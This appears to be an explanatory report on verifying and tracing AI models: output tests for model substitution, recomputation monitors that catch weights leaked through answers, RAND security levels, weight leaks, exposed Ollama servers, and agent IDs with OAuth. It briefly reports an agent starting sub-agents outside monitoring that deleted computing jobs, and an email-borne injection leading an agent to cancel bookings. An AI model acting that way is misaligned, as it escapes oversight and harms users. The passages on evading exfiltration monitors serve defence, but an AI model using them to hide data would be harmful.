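A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For AI models, the operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. With each answer, the operator computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the user's prompt. The user then checks the proof against the commitment.

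Such a proof relies on mathematics for its security, so the user doesn't have to trust a chipmaker or worry about who can open the server. It also covers a particular answer rather than the state of a machine at start-up. If Tolland switched to a cheaper model in the afternoon, it couldn't produce valid proofs for the afternoon's answers.

Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for everyday use with large models. According to Gloria Z, they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. With a thousandfold slowdown, a two-second answer would take 33 minutes, and with a ten-thousandfold slowdown it would take more than five and a half hours. The TEE that Schnabl and colleagues tested was only slightly slower than an ordinary processor. Zero-knowledge proofs might still be practical for a few important answers, such as those in a legal dispute, if the operator kept the records needed to prove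 them later.

Like remote attestation, these proofs cover only the copies that produce them, which is their most important limit for tracking. Tolland could prove that release 3 produced every answer the hospital received, even while other copies ran without producing any proofs. A proof also doesn't show where the computation took place or who asked for it, and a commitment, like a root hash, doesn't identify a model on its own.

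### A hospital and a rival state

The hospital mostly needs protection against a supplier that cuts corners. Its main concerns are unmeasured settings, outdated software and unreviewed code, and it can address all three with a competent auditor and a strict verifier. If Tolland says it rents from Google, the hospital can check the registry. Flashbots argues that ordinary cloud customers have worried little about physical attacks because they have contracts with their providers and can sue them. The hospital also doesn't need to know how many other copies of release 3 exist, as long as the right one handles its orders.

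A state checking whether a rival is keeping an AI agreement has almost the opposite priorities. It needs to know about every large data centre and all the work done there, so it cares more about ruling out undeclared copies than about the exact settings of a declared one. It also has to assume that the rival will physically open the servers, so proof that a machine is in a particular data centre is much less reassuring if the rival controls that data centre.

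The manufacturers' keys would worry some states more than others, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre might trust the keys but would have to consider whether the hosts had tampered with the chips. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have to consider both tampering and whether the keys could be trusted. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable for a treaty, and favours hardware that outsiders can audit.

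Gloria Z hopes that commercial demand for private AI services will fund much of the work that treaty verification needs. That seems plausible for complete measurements and reproducible builds, which customers like the hospital also want. Commercial demand is much less likely to fund defences against a government with its own laboratories because, as Gloria Z acknowledges, a company gains little from protecting its product against such an extreme adversary.

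## Checking a model's outputs against a reference copy

Attestation reports and zero-knowledge proofs exist only if the operator produces them. If Tolland offers neither, the hospital can still send prompts and study the answers. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same prompt vary and the hospital can learn little from just one. It can learn much more from a few hundred if it has answers from the genuine model to compare them with.

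### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a standard way to judge whether two sets of data come from the same source. The test compares outputs from a reference copy known to be genuine with outputs from the endpoint, the address where a service accepts requests.

1. Send the same 25 prompts to both, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each.
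2. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they match.
3. Average this similarity among the reference answers, among the endpoint's answers, and between the two sets.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result is the distance between the sets.
5. Estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce, for example by shuffling all the answers into two random groups many times.

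If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

A test's power is the share of altered models it catches. With a false alarm rate of 5%, this test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it caught about 75% of swaps between models in the Llama family and every other swap of one model for another.

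In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 because their outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as a different model would have, though the test couldn't show what the companies had changed.

The reference can be the developer's official service, or the same endpoint at an earlier date, instead of a copy of the weights. The hospital has no copy of release 3, but it could save a few hundred answers when the contract begins and test new answers against them each month. Like a changed root hash, a failed test would show that something had changed but not what, so the hospital would have to ask Tolland.

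### Cheaper tests

Tests that use short answers cost less. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a service to pick from a small set of letters, numbers or colours. Even when told to choose at random, models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. With five such questions and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models in which one model completely replaced another. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, not counting the reference answers, which the tester can reuse. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to the tools a model selects.

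A service may send only some of its requests to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that estimates this share by asking for random digits and strings. When the share was 30%, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. These figures exclude pairs of models that were too similar to tell apart.

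Such questions require few resources but are easy to spot. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest service could recognise them and send only those requests to the genuine model. They also note that their test is based on behaviour, so it can't distinguish a substituted model from a hidden prompt, an added search tool or a changed setting.

Honest services differ a lot. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies offering the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attributed this to differences in compression and low-level software, so a flag doesn't by itself show fraud.

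### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate substitution from ordinary differences in settings. The tester needs the weights of the advertised model, and uses them to calculate how surprising each returned answer is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely the token at position t was under the model, Hₜ is the expected value of sₜ, and σₜ² is its variance. A typical answer scores near zero, and a score above 3 is rare.

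A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that look odd. The method first adjusts for the shift by finding the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) that best centres the scores. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and raises an alarm only if this count exceeds what honest configurations would normally produce, judging by the most variable of the 16 to 19 that the researchers tried.

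On 26 real endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers also adjusted two earlier tests, one of them adapted from Gao and colleagues' test, to tolerate the same range of settings. After that change, neither test caught any of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison.

The table shows the new method's power for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 ordinary user requests. The researchers simulated the substitution by mixing real answers from other models with genuine ones they generated themselves.

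| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same model on two hosts. The test usually detected a swap to the previous version on one host and almost never on the other, so passing is weak evidence that a provider hasn't made that swap. Across both models and both kinds of request in the study, the test's power against 10% substitution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases.

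### Resellers that may sell one model as another

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent audit of real services. It covers "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models where the developer doesn't sell them. The audit found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the 17, so a researcher who received the wrong model might not find anyone to complain to.

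The audit tested eight models at each of three resellers. It used a tool called LLMmap, which sends crafted prompts and identifies the known model whose answers are closest. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. At another, the model sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B.

Four of the eleven don't look like cheating, because they pointed to a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which is unlikely to save money. They could be upgrades or mistakes by LLMmap. When the researchers tested LLMmap on endpoints they had built, it wrongly failed endpoints with no substitution 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.67%. These tests covered only three kinds of substitution.

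The biggest drop in quality occurred at endpoints that passed the identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The audit doesn't establish the cause.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A tester who has the model's weights could rerun the prompt and compare the answers instead of using statistical tests, but the answer often changes between runs even with the randomness turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers.

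The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each sum rounds back down to 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

The order in which a real system performs its calculations depends on the type of GPU, the software, and how many requests the server is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, other customers' requests can even affect which weights process a token. Most of the resulting differences are harmless, but a tiny one can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model produces, and the rest of the answer then follows from that different token.

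### Sharing the random seed

A model's "random" choices come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the verifier knows the seed, it can repeat the random part exactly, so only rounding can explain any difference. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, works this way.

1. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole returned answer into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the model's score for every possible token at every position, and is typically several times more efficient than generating the answer afresh.
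2. It uses the seed to recreate the random noise that the provider should have added to those scores.
3. At each position it finds the token with the highest total, which is the one the provider should have returned.
4. It subtracts the total of the token actually returned from this highest total. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero.
5. It averages the gaps, limiting the extreme ones, and compares the result with honest runs.

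The expected token is the one with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. Suppose the two largest totals are 4.62 and 4.61. A difference in rounding could easily explain why a provider returned the second token, but it would not explain a token with a total of 1.90.

When the model and the reference copy used the same random seed, more than 98% of their tokens matched exactly. A provider therefore has very little room to use a different model unnoticed, whereas any answers with the right statistics would pass a test that compares only averages.

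Karvonen and colleagues report AUC, a measure of how well the test separates altered systems from unaltered ones, where 1 is a perfect score. They use a strict version calculated only over false-positive rates up to 1%. Token-DiFR detected compression to four bits per weight with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text.

Subtler changes took more tokens to detect. Detecting that the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at lower precision usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one mixture-of-experts model, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when it had to allow for several kinds of hardware that an honest provider might use, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

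Other methods compare the model's internal activations, which carry more information than its words. Karvonen and colleagues' version detected four-bit compression from two tokens. An earlier method, *TOPLOC*, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It reports perfect accuracy in its own tests, including for changes in precision, but Karvonen and colleagues say its single threshold fails on compression. Both methods require the provider to record the activations and hand them over. Matching activations show only that the model could have processed the text, because a dishonest provider could produce an answer some other way and then run it through the right model.

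A customer of an open-weight service can try recomputing outputs without a seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice of tokens. This should catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one the rest of the time. To make normal traffic checkable, the provider must accept or reveal seeds and explain exactly how it picks tokens. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts text for a larger one.

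### Looking for weights hidden in answers

Recomputation can also help a developer protect its private weights. An intruder who controls a server might leak them a little at a time by encoding them in the wording of answers that look normal to customers. In November 2025, four of the six DiFR researchers and another colleague proposed a way to detect this.

In one design, a trusted system logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate server recomputes a random sample of the answers. The server labels a token "safe" if rounding could plausibly explain it. It labels other tokens "suspicious" if the model ranked them highly and "dangerous" if not. The server needs the ranking because the plausibility score alone gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1% of honestly generated tokens in one model.

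The labels limit how much information an intruder can send. If the check accepts n different tokens at a position, the choice among them carries at most log₂ n bits. That is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two, and three bits for eight. Without the check, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would allow about 17 bits per position.

The researchers tested models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the 30-billion-weight model, they cut the capacity available for hidden data to less than 0.5%, with a false-positive rate below 0.01%. That rate counts only honest tokens labelled dangerous. In their main results, they allow up to another 0.5% of tokens to be labelled suspicious.

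If a service sends out 1 TB a day, an intruder who could use all of it could steal a 1 TB model in a day. If the intruder could use only 0.5% of it, the limit would be 5 GB a day and the theft would take 200 days. The 200-day figure is estimated from a theoretical ceiling, so a real theft would probably take longer.

### Adding up weak evidence

Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would produce seven or eight false alarms in 250 answers of 300 tokens each (75,000 tokens). Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found a similar problem in practice in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. When they set the earlier rule to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, it did so in at least 98% of honest runs of 250 answers. The comparison is a little harsh, since the earlier design let each developer decide how to combine the labels.

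Their replacement judges whole answers and keeps a running total of the evidence. For each answer, it records whether any token differed from the expected one by more than a set margin. Trusted traffic gives an upper estimate, q, of how often this happens honestly. After each answer the monitor multiplies its evidence by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 if not, and λ is a weight chosen from earlier answers. With q = 0.04 and λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.8 and a clean answer multiplies it by 0.8. If mismatches occur at the honest rate, the average factor is 0.04 × 5.8 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow.

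The monitor averages the evidence over seven margins. This average starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. A quantity that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200 times its starting value. The risk of setting q too low adds another 0.5%, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This limit holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to set q, so a developer that changes its serving software may have to calibrate again.

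The monitor raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated honest runs for each of four models, although the runs reused the same small pool of answers. It caught every simulated leak by an intruder who didn't know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

Intruders who knew the seeds were harder to catch. The monitor found all the faster leaks from Qwen3-32B within 250 answers, but none from Qwen3-30B-A3B, where large mismatches are more common in honest traffic and make leaks harder to detect. Some of the leaks it missed carried a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 1 TB model would take about 270 trillion tokens, so the weights would be fairly safe, but a password is short enough to leak at that rate.

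### What the checks can't reach

The developer can recompute a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 would very probably include at least 100. This works only if the intruder can't predict the sample or alter the logs, and if the server doing the checking is secure.

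An alarm can also help with attribution. Grouping the mismatches by machine may show which server has been compromised, and grouping them by account may show who has been receiving the data. But an account with many mismatches could belong to an innocent customer with unusual prompts, so the developer would still have to investigate.

All of these methods need a reference. Anyone can recompute an open-weight model's answers, but only the developer and those it trusts can do so for a private model. Everyone else has to rely on comparing sets of answers. A lineage test could suggest that an unknown service runs some derivative of release 3, but Tolland would need to find the service first. An outsider can't test a copy that answers only its owner's prompts on a machine with no public endpoint.

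Monitoring answers also covers only weights smuggled out through the answers themselves. If an insider copied the weights from storage, or an intruder took a backup, every answer from the server would still match the reference.

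## Stolen, leaked and freely released weights

If the contractor who left Tolland posts release 3 on a file-sharing site, strangers can run it on machines Tolland doesn't know about. Tolland gets no logs from those machines and can't switch the model off. Nobody running a copy has to produce an attestation report. The hash also soon stops identifying copies, because people usually compress a model before running it at home, and compression changes the hash. Releasing the decryption key only to attested machines would not have helped, since the contractor took an unencrypted copy.

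A developer can stop misuse much faster when it keeps the model on its own servers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an April 2026 case in which contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. But it learned from an outside tip, after the access had been open for several weeks, so the ability to cut off access helps only once somebody notices a problem.

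A theft of weights can be even harder to notice, because the original file stays where it was. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that stealing the file spares a thief the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. The thief then needs only the model's design, which the weights may reveal, and enough hardware to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

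### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report sets out five levels of protection for weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The table follows the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which proposed checking answers for hidden weights.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
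| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others, requiring only a plausible claim that the system would stop most such operations. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can do, so the top two levels are the hardest to assess.

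The levels measure how hard it is to steal weights, not how well a developer could find a stolen copy afterwards. RAND left planning for after a theft out of its study.

### Where developers stood in 2026

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it aims to protect the weights of its most capable models against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The aim excludes both states that use novel attacks and "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. This aim seems slightly below SL3, which covers insiders.

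Some of Anthropic's controls should also help trace a leak. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, which should leave a record of who asked and who agreed. Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems make copying several terabytes slower and easier to detect.

The company published another risk report in August. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop the attackers it excludes. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow, because stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get at a model's abilities in other ways.

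Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels but doesn't state which one Google has reached. For models that could add substantially to the harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "2+", which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully replace any of Google's own teams working on AI capabilities. Google says the recommendations will work only if the whole field follows them.

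OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists protections such as encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that several people approve access. The company strengthened them in 2026 for its Astra model, whose hacking abilities it was about to rate as critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced better weight protection in August, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the company had begun encrypting checkpoints. Neither announcement gives a RAND level.

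Outsiders have had to estimate these companies' security levels. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates them at roughly SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker also gives an estimate and warns that nobody has stated the figures publicly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for the highest level, was first released only in 2026.

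An investigator can't assume that a private model runs only where its developer says it does. A state that stole the weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### LLaMA and Miqu

RAND counted at least one case by 2024, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

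Meta offered LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and by early March somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta does not seem to have publicly identified the person responsible. If it gave every researcher the same files, nobody could have told from the leaked copy which researcher had originally received it.

Meta soon abandoned this secrecy and published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that Meta still promised to protect its unreleased frontier models.

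A Mistral model appeared online in January 2024 under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was a leak. According to reports, he blamed an employee of a customer with early access and said that the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. His statement did not make clear whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. If it did, this could be the best public example of a watermark tracing a leak. To identify the customer, Mistral would have needed a different mark in each copy or other evidence, such as its own records.

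Identifying who leaked LLaMA and Miqu would not have recovered the copies. Free models have long since surpassed both, so the copies matter little now, but that would not reassure the developer of a more dangerous model.

Both leaks became known because somebody posted the weights publicly. If a thief kept stolen weights private, the theft might never be discovered. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. The two known leaks are therefore almost no help in estimating how many thefts have occurred.

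Stolen know-how would be even harder to trace than stolen weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some techniques can leak in a brief conversation. If a rival used those techniques to train a new model, its weights would have no matching hash or inherited fingerprint to connect them to the victim.

### Counting servers that anyone can reach

Developers of open-weight models can count downloads but not running copies. The best public attempt to count running copies is *Silent Brothers*, a 2026 study by the security research group SentinelLABS with Censys, a company that scans the internet. They looked for Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama can be reached only from the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting.

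Over 293 days, the scan recorded 175,108 hosts (computers reachable over the internet) in 130 countries. Most did not stay online for long, and 36% appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts produced roughly three-quarters of the observations.

The headline number is therefore a total over many months, and far fewer hosts were online at once. The scan made 7.23 million observations:

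7,230,000 ÷ 293 ≈ 24,700 observations per day

Each host detected on a given day produces at least one observation, so the scan detected at most about 24,700 hosts on an average day. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a similar one-day count of 21,100 in September 2025.

Censys then tried to remove decoys, which security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. More than half of the hosts were in one Amazon network, and over 70% of those offered at least 49 services, which would be very unusual for a real AI server. Excluding hosts with more than 45 services left about 10,600. Censys sent two simple questions to every model on these hosts, and about 1,500 hosts returned at least one answer.

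The number of hosts also differs from the number of running copies. SentinelLABS found an average of three or four models installed per host, but an installed model may not be running. The most useful figure for running copies comes from a group of 5,000 capable and reliable hosts, which were online 87% of the time and had an average of 1.8 models running. That is about 9,000 running copies, and the group is only a small part of the total.

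Formats that store each weight in 4 bits made up 72% of the compression formats SentinelLABS observed, and 16-bit formats made up 19%. Most of the model files therefore won't match the hash of a developer's full-precision release. An investigator who obtained a file might still match it to a popular compressed version, since many people download the same one.

### What the scan misses

The scan missed any machine whose owner kept Ollama's default setting, as a careful owner would. It also missed models running behind company firewalls or on other software. There could be many times more private copies than exposed ones, and the scan provides no way to estimate how many.

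The running models Censys counted were also mostly small. About 87% took up 10 GB or less, and just over 1% took up more than 50 GB. A stolen frontier model could take up terabytes and would need a group of expensive GPUs, so it would probably be in a data centre and not on a home computer. Someone looking for one would do better to start with whoever buys or rents large amounts of computing power.

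Even for exposed servers, the scan has to rely on what the server reports, and an owner can rename a model. Asking the model is also unreliable. One server returned instructions that described its model as ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, although OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights.

### Why an internet address is not an operator

An internet address identifies a connection to a network. The network's owner may know which customer was using the address at a particular time, but an outsider usually doesn't. The address may belong to a household of five people or to a hosting company with thousands of customers. Censys found groups of servers at two companies that probably set up Ollama for their clients, but couldn't tell how much control the clients had.

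SentinelLABS couldn't classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. It describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous, but the share of hosts whose operators are unknown is probably higher. Knowing that a host is on a home broadband network doesn't reveal who runs it, though a court might be able to get the name from the broadband company.

The person who sent a harmful request may also be someone other than the server's owner. Anyone can send prompts to an open server with no password, and 48% of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or contacting other services. SentinelLABS warns that a stranger could use such a server to make malicious traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. An investigator who traced the address would find the victim of the misuse. The server's logs might help trace the sender,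 if the owner kept any.

The options for stopping a copy depend on where it runs. A cloud firm can shut down a customer's server, but often no company can shut down a machine on a home network. SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could turn off all the hosts it found.

The models come from far fewer places. The Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families ranked first, second and third by every count SentinelLABS made. The developer's decision to release a model is therefore the last point at which one organisation can control all its copies.

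### Two views of open release

According to RAND, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Google says that anyone with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. These hosts were a tiny share of the total, but the scan could detect only instructions that the servers disclosed.

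Supporters of open release point out that it lets people study, modify and use a model without asking its developer. A hospital with its own copy can keep patient records on its own machines and continue using the model if the supplier withdraws it. VentureBeat's 2023 article quotes a Stanford policy brief that described the evidence of added risk from open models as "quite limited". Models have become far more capable since then, so that assessment may not apply today.

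Open release also makes a model easier to recognise, because anyone can get the reference copy needed for output checks and lineage tests. Outsiders would have no such copy of a model that a government trained in secret. In a 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic says the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military and security services, and lists misuse by others as a secondary concern.

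Open release makes it easier to work out which model produced an answer but harder to find out who is running it. For a small model with modest abilities, the added scrutiny seems well worth the loss of control. But if a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, recognising it afterwards would do little to make up for the harm.

Much of the disagreement is about how much risk a release adds when similar models are already available. Google's framework allows weaker security when a model is no more capable than less-protected public ones, or when the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. That is reasonable for one company, but each release then weakens the case for protecting the next model of similar ability. Developers also can't take weights back after publishing them, which is a good argument for waiting when the risks are unclear.

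### Copies that no person runs

A model might one day copy its own weights to another machine and keep running there without a human operator. Google lists this among the risks its security measures should reduce. According to a blogger's account of Anthropic's August report, AI agents acted against real targets on the internet in ten of 122 runs of a UK government test in July 2026. The blogger mentions no case of a model copying its weights out of a developer's systems.

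Keeping track of agents inside those systems is already difficult. In another incident from the same report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that the company's monitoring did not cover, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic discovered these agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

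## Identifying agent instances and their principals

Tolland's twenty agents all ran on release 3, so identifying the weights couldn't show which agent had cancelled the two hundred bookings. The agents differed in their tasks, their clients and the messages they had read, none of which is recorded in the weights. Without Tolland's own log, an investigator might have had only the booking system's records, and Tolland's name might have been all they contained.

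An agent can also use more than one model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program that sends information to a model, reads the reply and calls the tool or service specified in it, repeating this until the task is done. This definition treats the model as separate from the agent, so Tolland could switch the fourteenth agent from release 3 to a rented model halfway through a shipment, and the agent would keep the same task, memory and permissions.

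### What an agent ID contains

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance an ID with two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string. In their example, half of it is shared by every instance of a system and the other half is specific to one instance. The attributes can be anything that helps somebody decide whether to deal with the instance, or investigate it later. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a description of the system, a database of its known incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

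The links between instances are the most useful part for attribution. Suppose a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies. The phone company stores an ID with the record of each call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, then ask the company running it for the user's name. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might identify the user anyway by tracing IP addresses, so the IDs may only save time. The scammer could also avoid companies that issue IDs.

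The company that runs the system for its users issues the ID. Issuing one is easy when a user opens a new chat, but other cases need rules.

| What the user does | Suggested ID |
|---|---|
| Reloads a saved conversation | The original ID |
| Regenerates an answer and continues both versions | Two IDs, each linked to the original |
| Combines several instances into one system | A new ID, linked to those of the parts |
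| Fine-tunes the model | A new system identifier, linked to the old one |

A company can apply these rules only to what it can see. If a user pastes an old conversation into a new chat, the company loses the link between the two. If a user combines agents from two companies on a home computer, neither company knows about the resulting system.

Anyone who receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the stated issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. An encrypted connection prevents alteration, and a digital signature exposes a forged ID. Stopping an attacker from attaching somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent is harder. Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographically binding the ID to each output, as the C2PA standard binds claims about the origin of a photograph or video to the file.

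A genuine ID can still contain mistakes. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card it published at launch, so an ID linked to that card would have described an older model.

### Why anyone would show one

Users gain little by having their agents show ID, so most of the pressure to do so has to come from the services that agents visit. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July report from the network company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic was no longer human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%. A website can block a faulty agent's access key or internet address, but the agent can still cause trouble elsewhere. If the agent showed the same ID everywhere, several websites could report it to the company running it, which could shut it down.

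Chan and colleagues compare the adoption of agent IDs to that of HTTPS, the secure version of the web's main protocol. No central authority forced websites to adopt HTTPS, but browsers began warning visitors about sites that hadn't. Services could similarly reserve their most reliable connections for agents with IDs, and governments could require IDs for large payments.

### From a clerk's approval to an agent's permission

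The booking system also has to check what an agent may do and on whose behalf. Kasselman and colleagues propose using OAuth, a framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. If the booking system had used OAuth, the furniture importer's request would have gone as follows.

1. Tolland's own identity system checks the fourteenth agent and its surroundings, then issues a short-lived credential that ties a cryptographic key to that agent's identifier.
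2. The importer's clerk asks the agent to confirm the week's deliveries, and the agent sends the clerk to the booking system's login page.
3. The clerk logs in, preferably with a passkey, and approves a list of permissions.
4. The booking system's authorization server sends the agent a code. The agent returns the code and proves its own identity with the credential from step 1.
5. The server issues an access token, a signed record of what the clerk approved.
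6. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the booking system checks it before acting.

The booking system can check the signature locally or query the authorization server to see whether the token is still valid. It then compares the request with the token's contents.

| Part of the token | In this example | What the booking system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Tolland's fourteenth agent | Is this the agent making the request? |
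| Subject | The furniture importer | Do these bookings belong to the importer? |
| Audience | The booking system | Was the token meant for this service? |
| Scope | View and confirm deliveries | Does the scope cover this action? |
| Expiry | 30 minutes after issue | Has the token run out? |

The two hundred cancellations would have failed because the bookings belonged to somebody else and because the scope didn't include cancelling. The record would also have identified both the agent and the importer. If the agents had used a static API key, a fixed string that works much like a password, all twenty could have shared it and looked identical to the booking system. Kasselman and colleagues advise against such keys because they don't convey an identity and work for anyone who copies them.

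The draft doesn't cover how to turn a plain-language task into a list of permissions, which may be the hardest step. A hurried clerk might approve "manage bookings" when the task was only to confirm deliveries. The stranger's email could then have made the agent use a valid token to cancel all the importer's bookings.

The draft also bars the model from seeing the agent's credentials, so that hidden instructions can't make the model reveal them. But the instructions can still make the model choose a harmful action, which the agent's program will then carry out using those credentials.

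### Passing permission to a sub-agent

Suppose the fourteenth agent needs help from a customs agent run by another firm. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that it exchange its access token for a new one rather than forward it, because the customs agent could do everything the forwarded token allows, and so could anyone who found that token in a log. The fourteenth agent gives its token to its authorization server and receives a signed grant, which it presents to the customs firm's server. That server then issues a token for the customs firm's service. Each server applies its own rules and can limit the new token to what the task needs.

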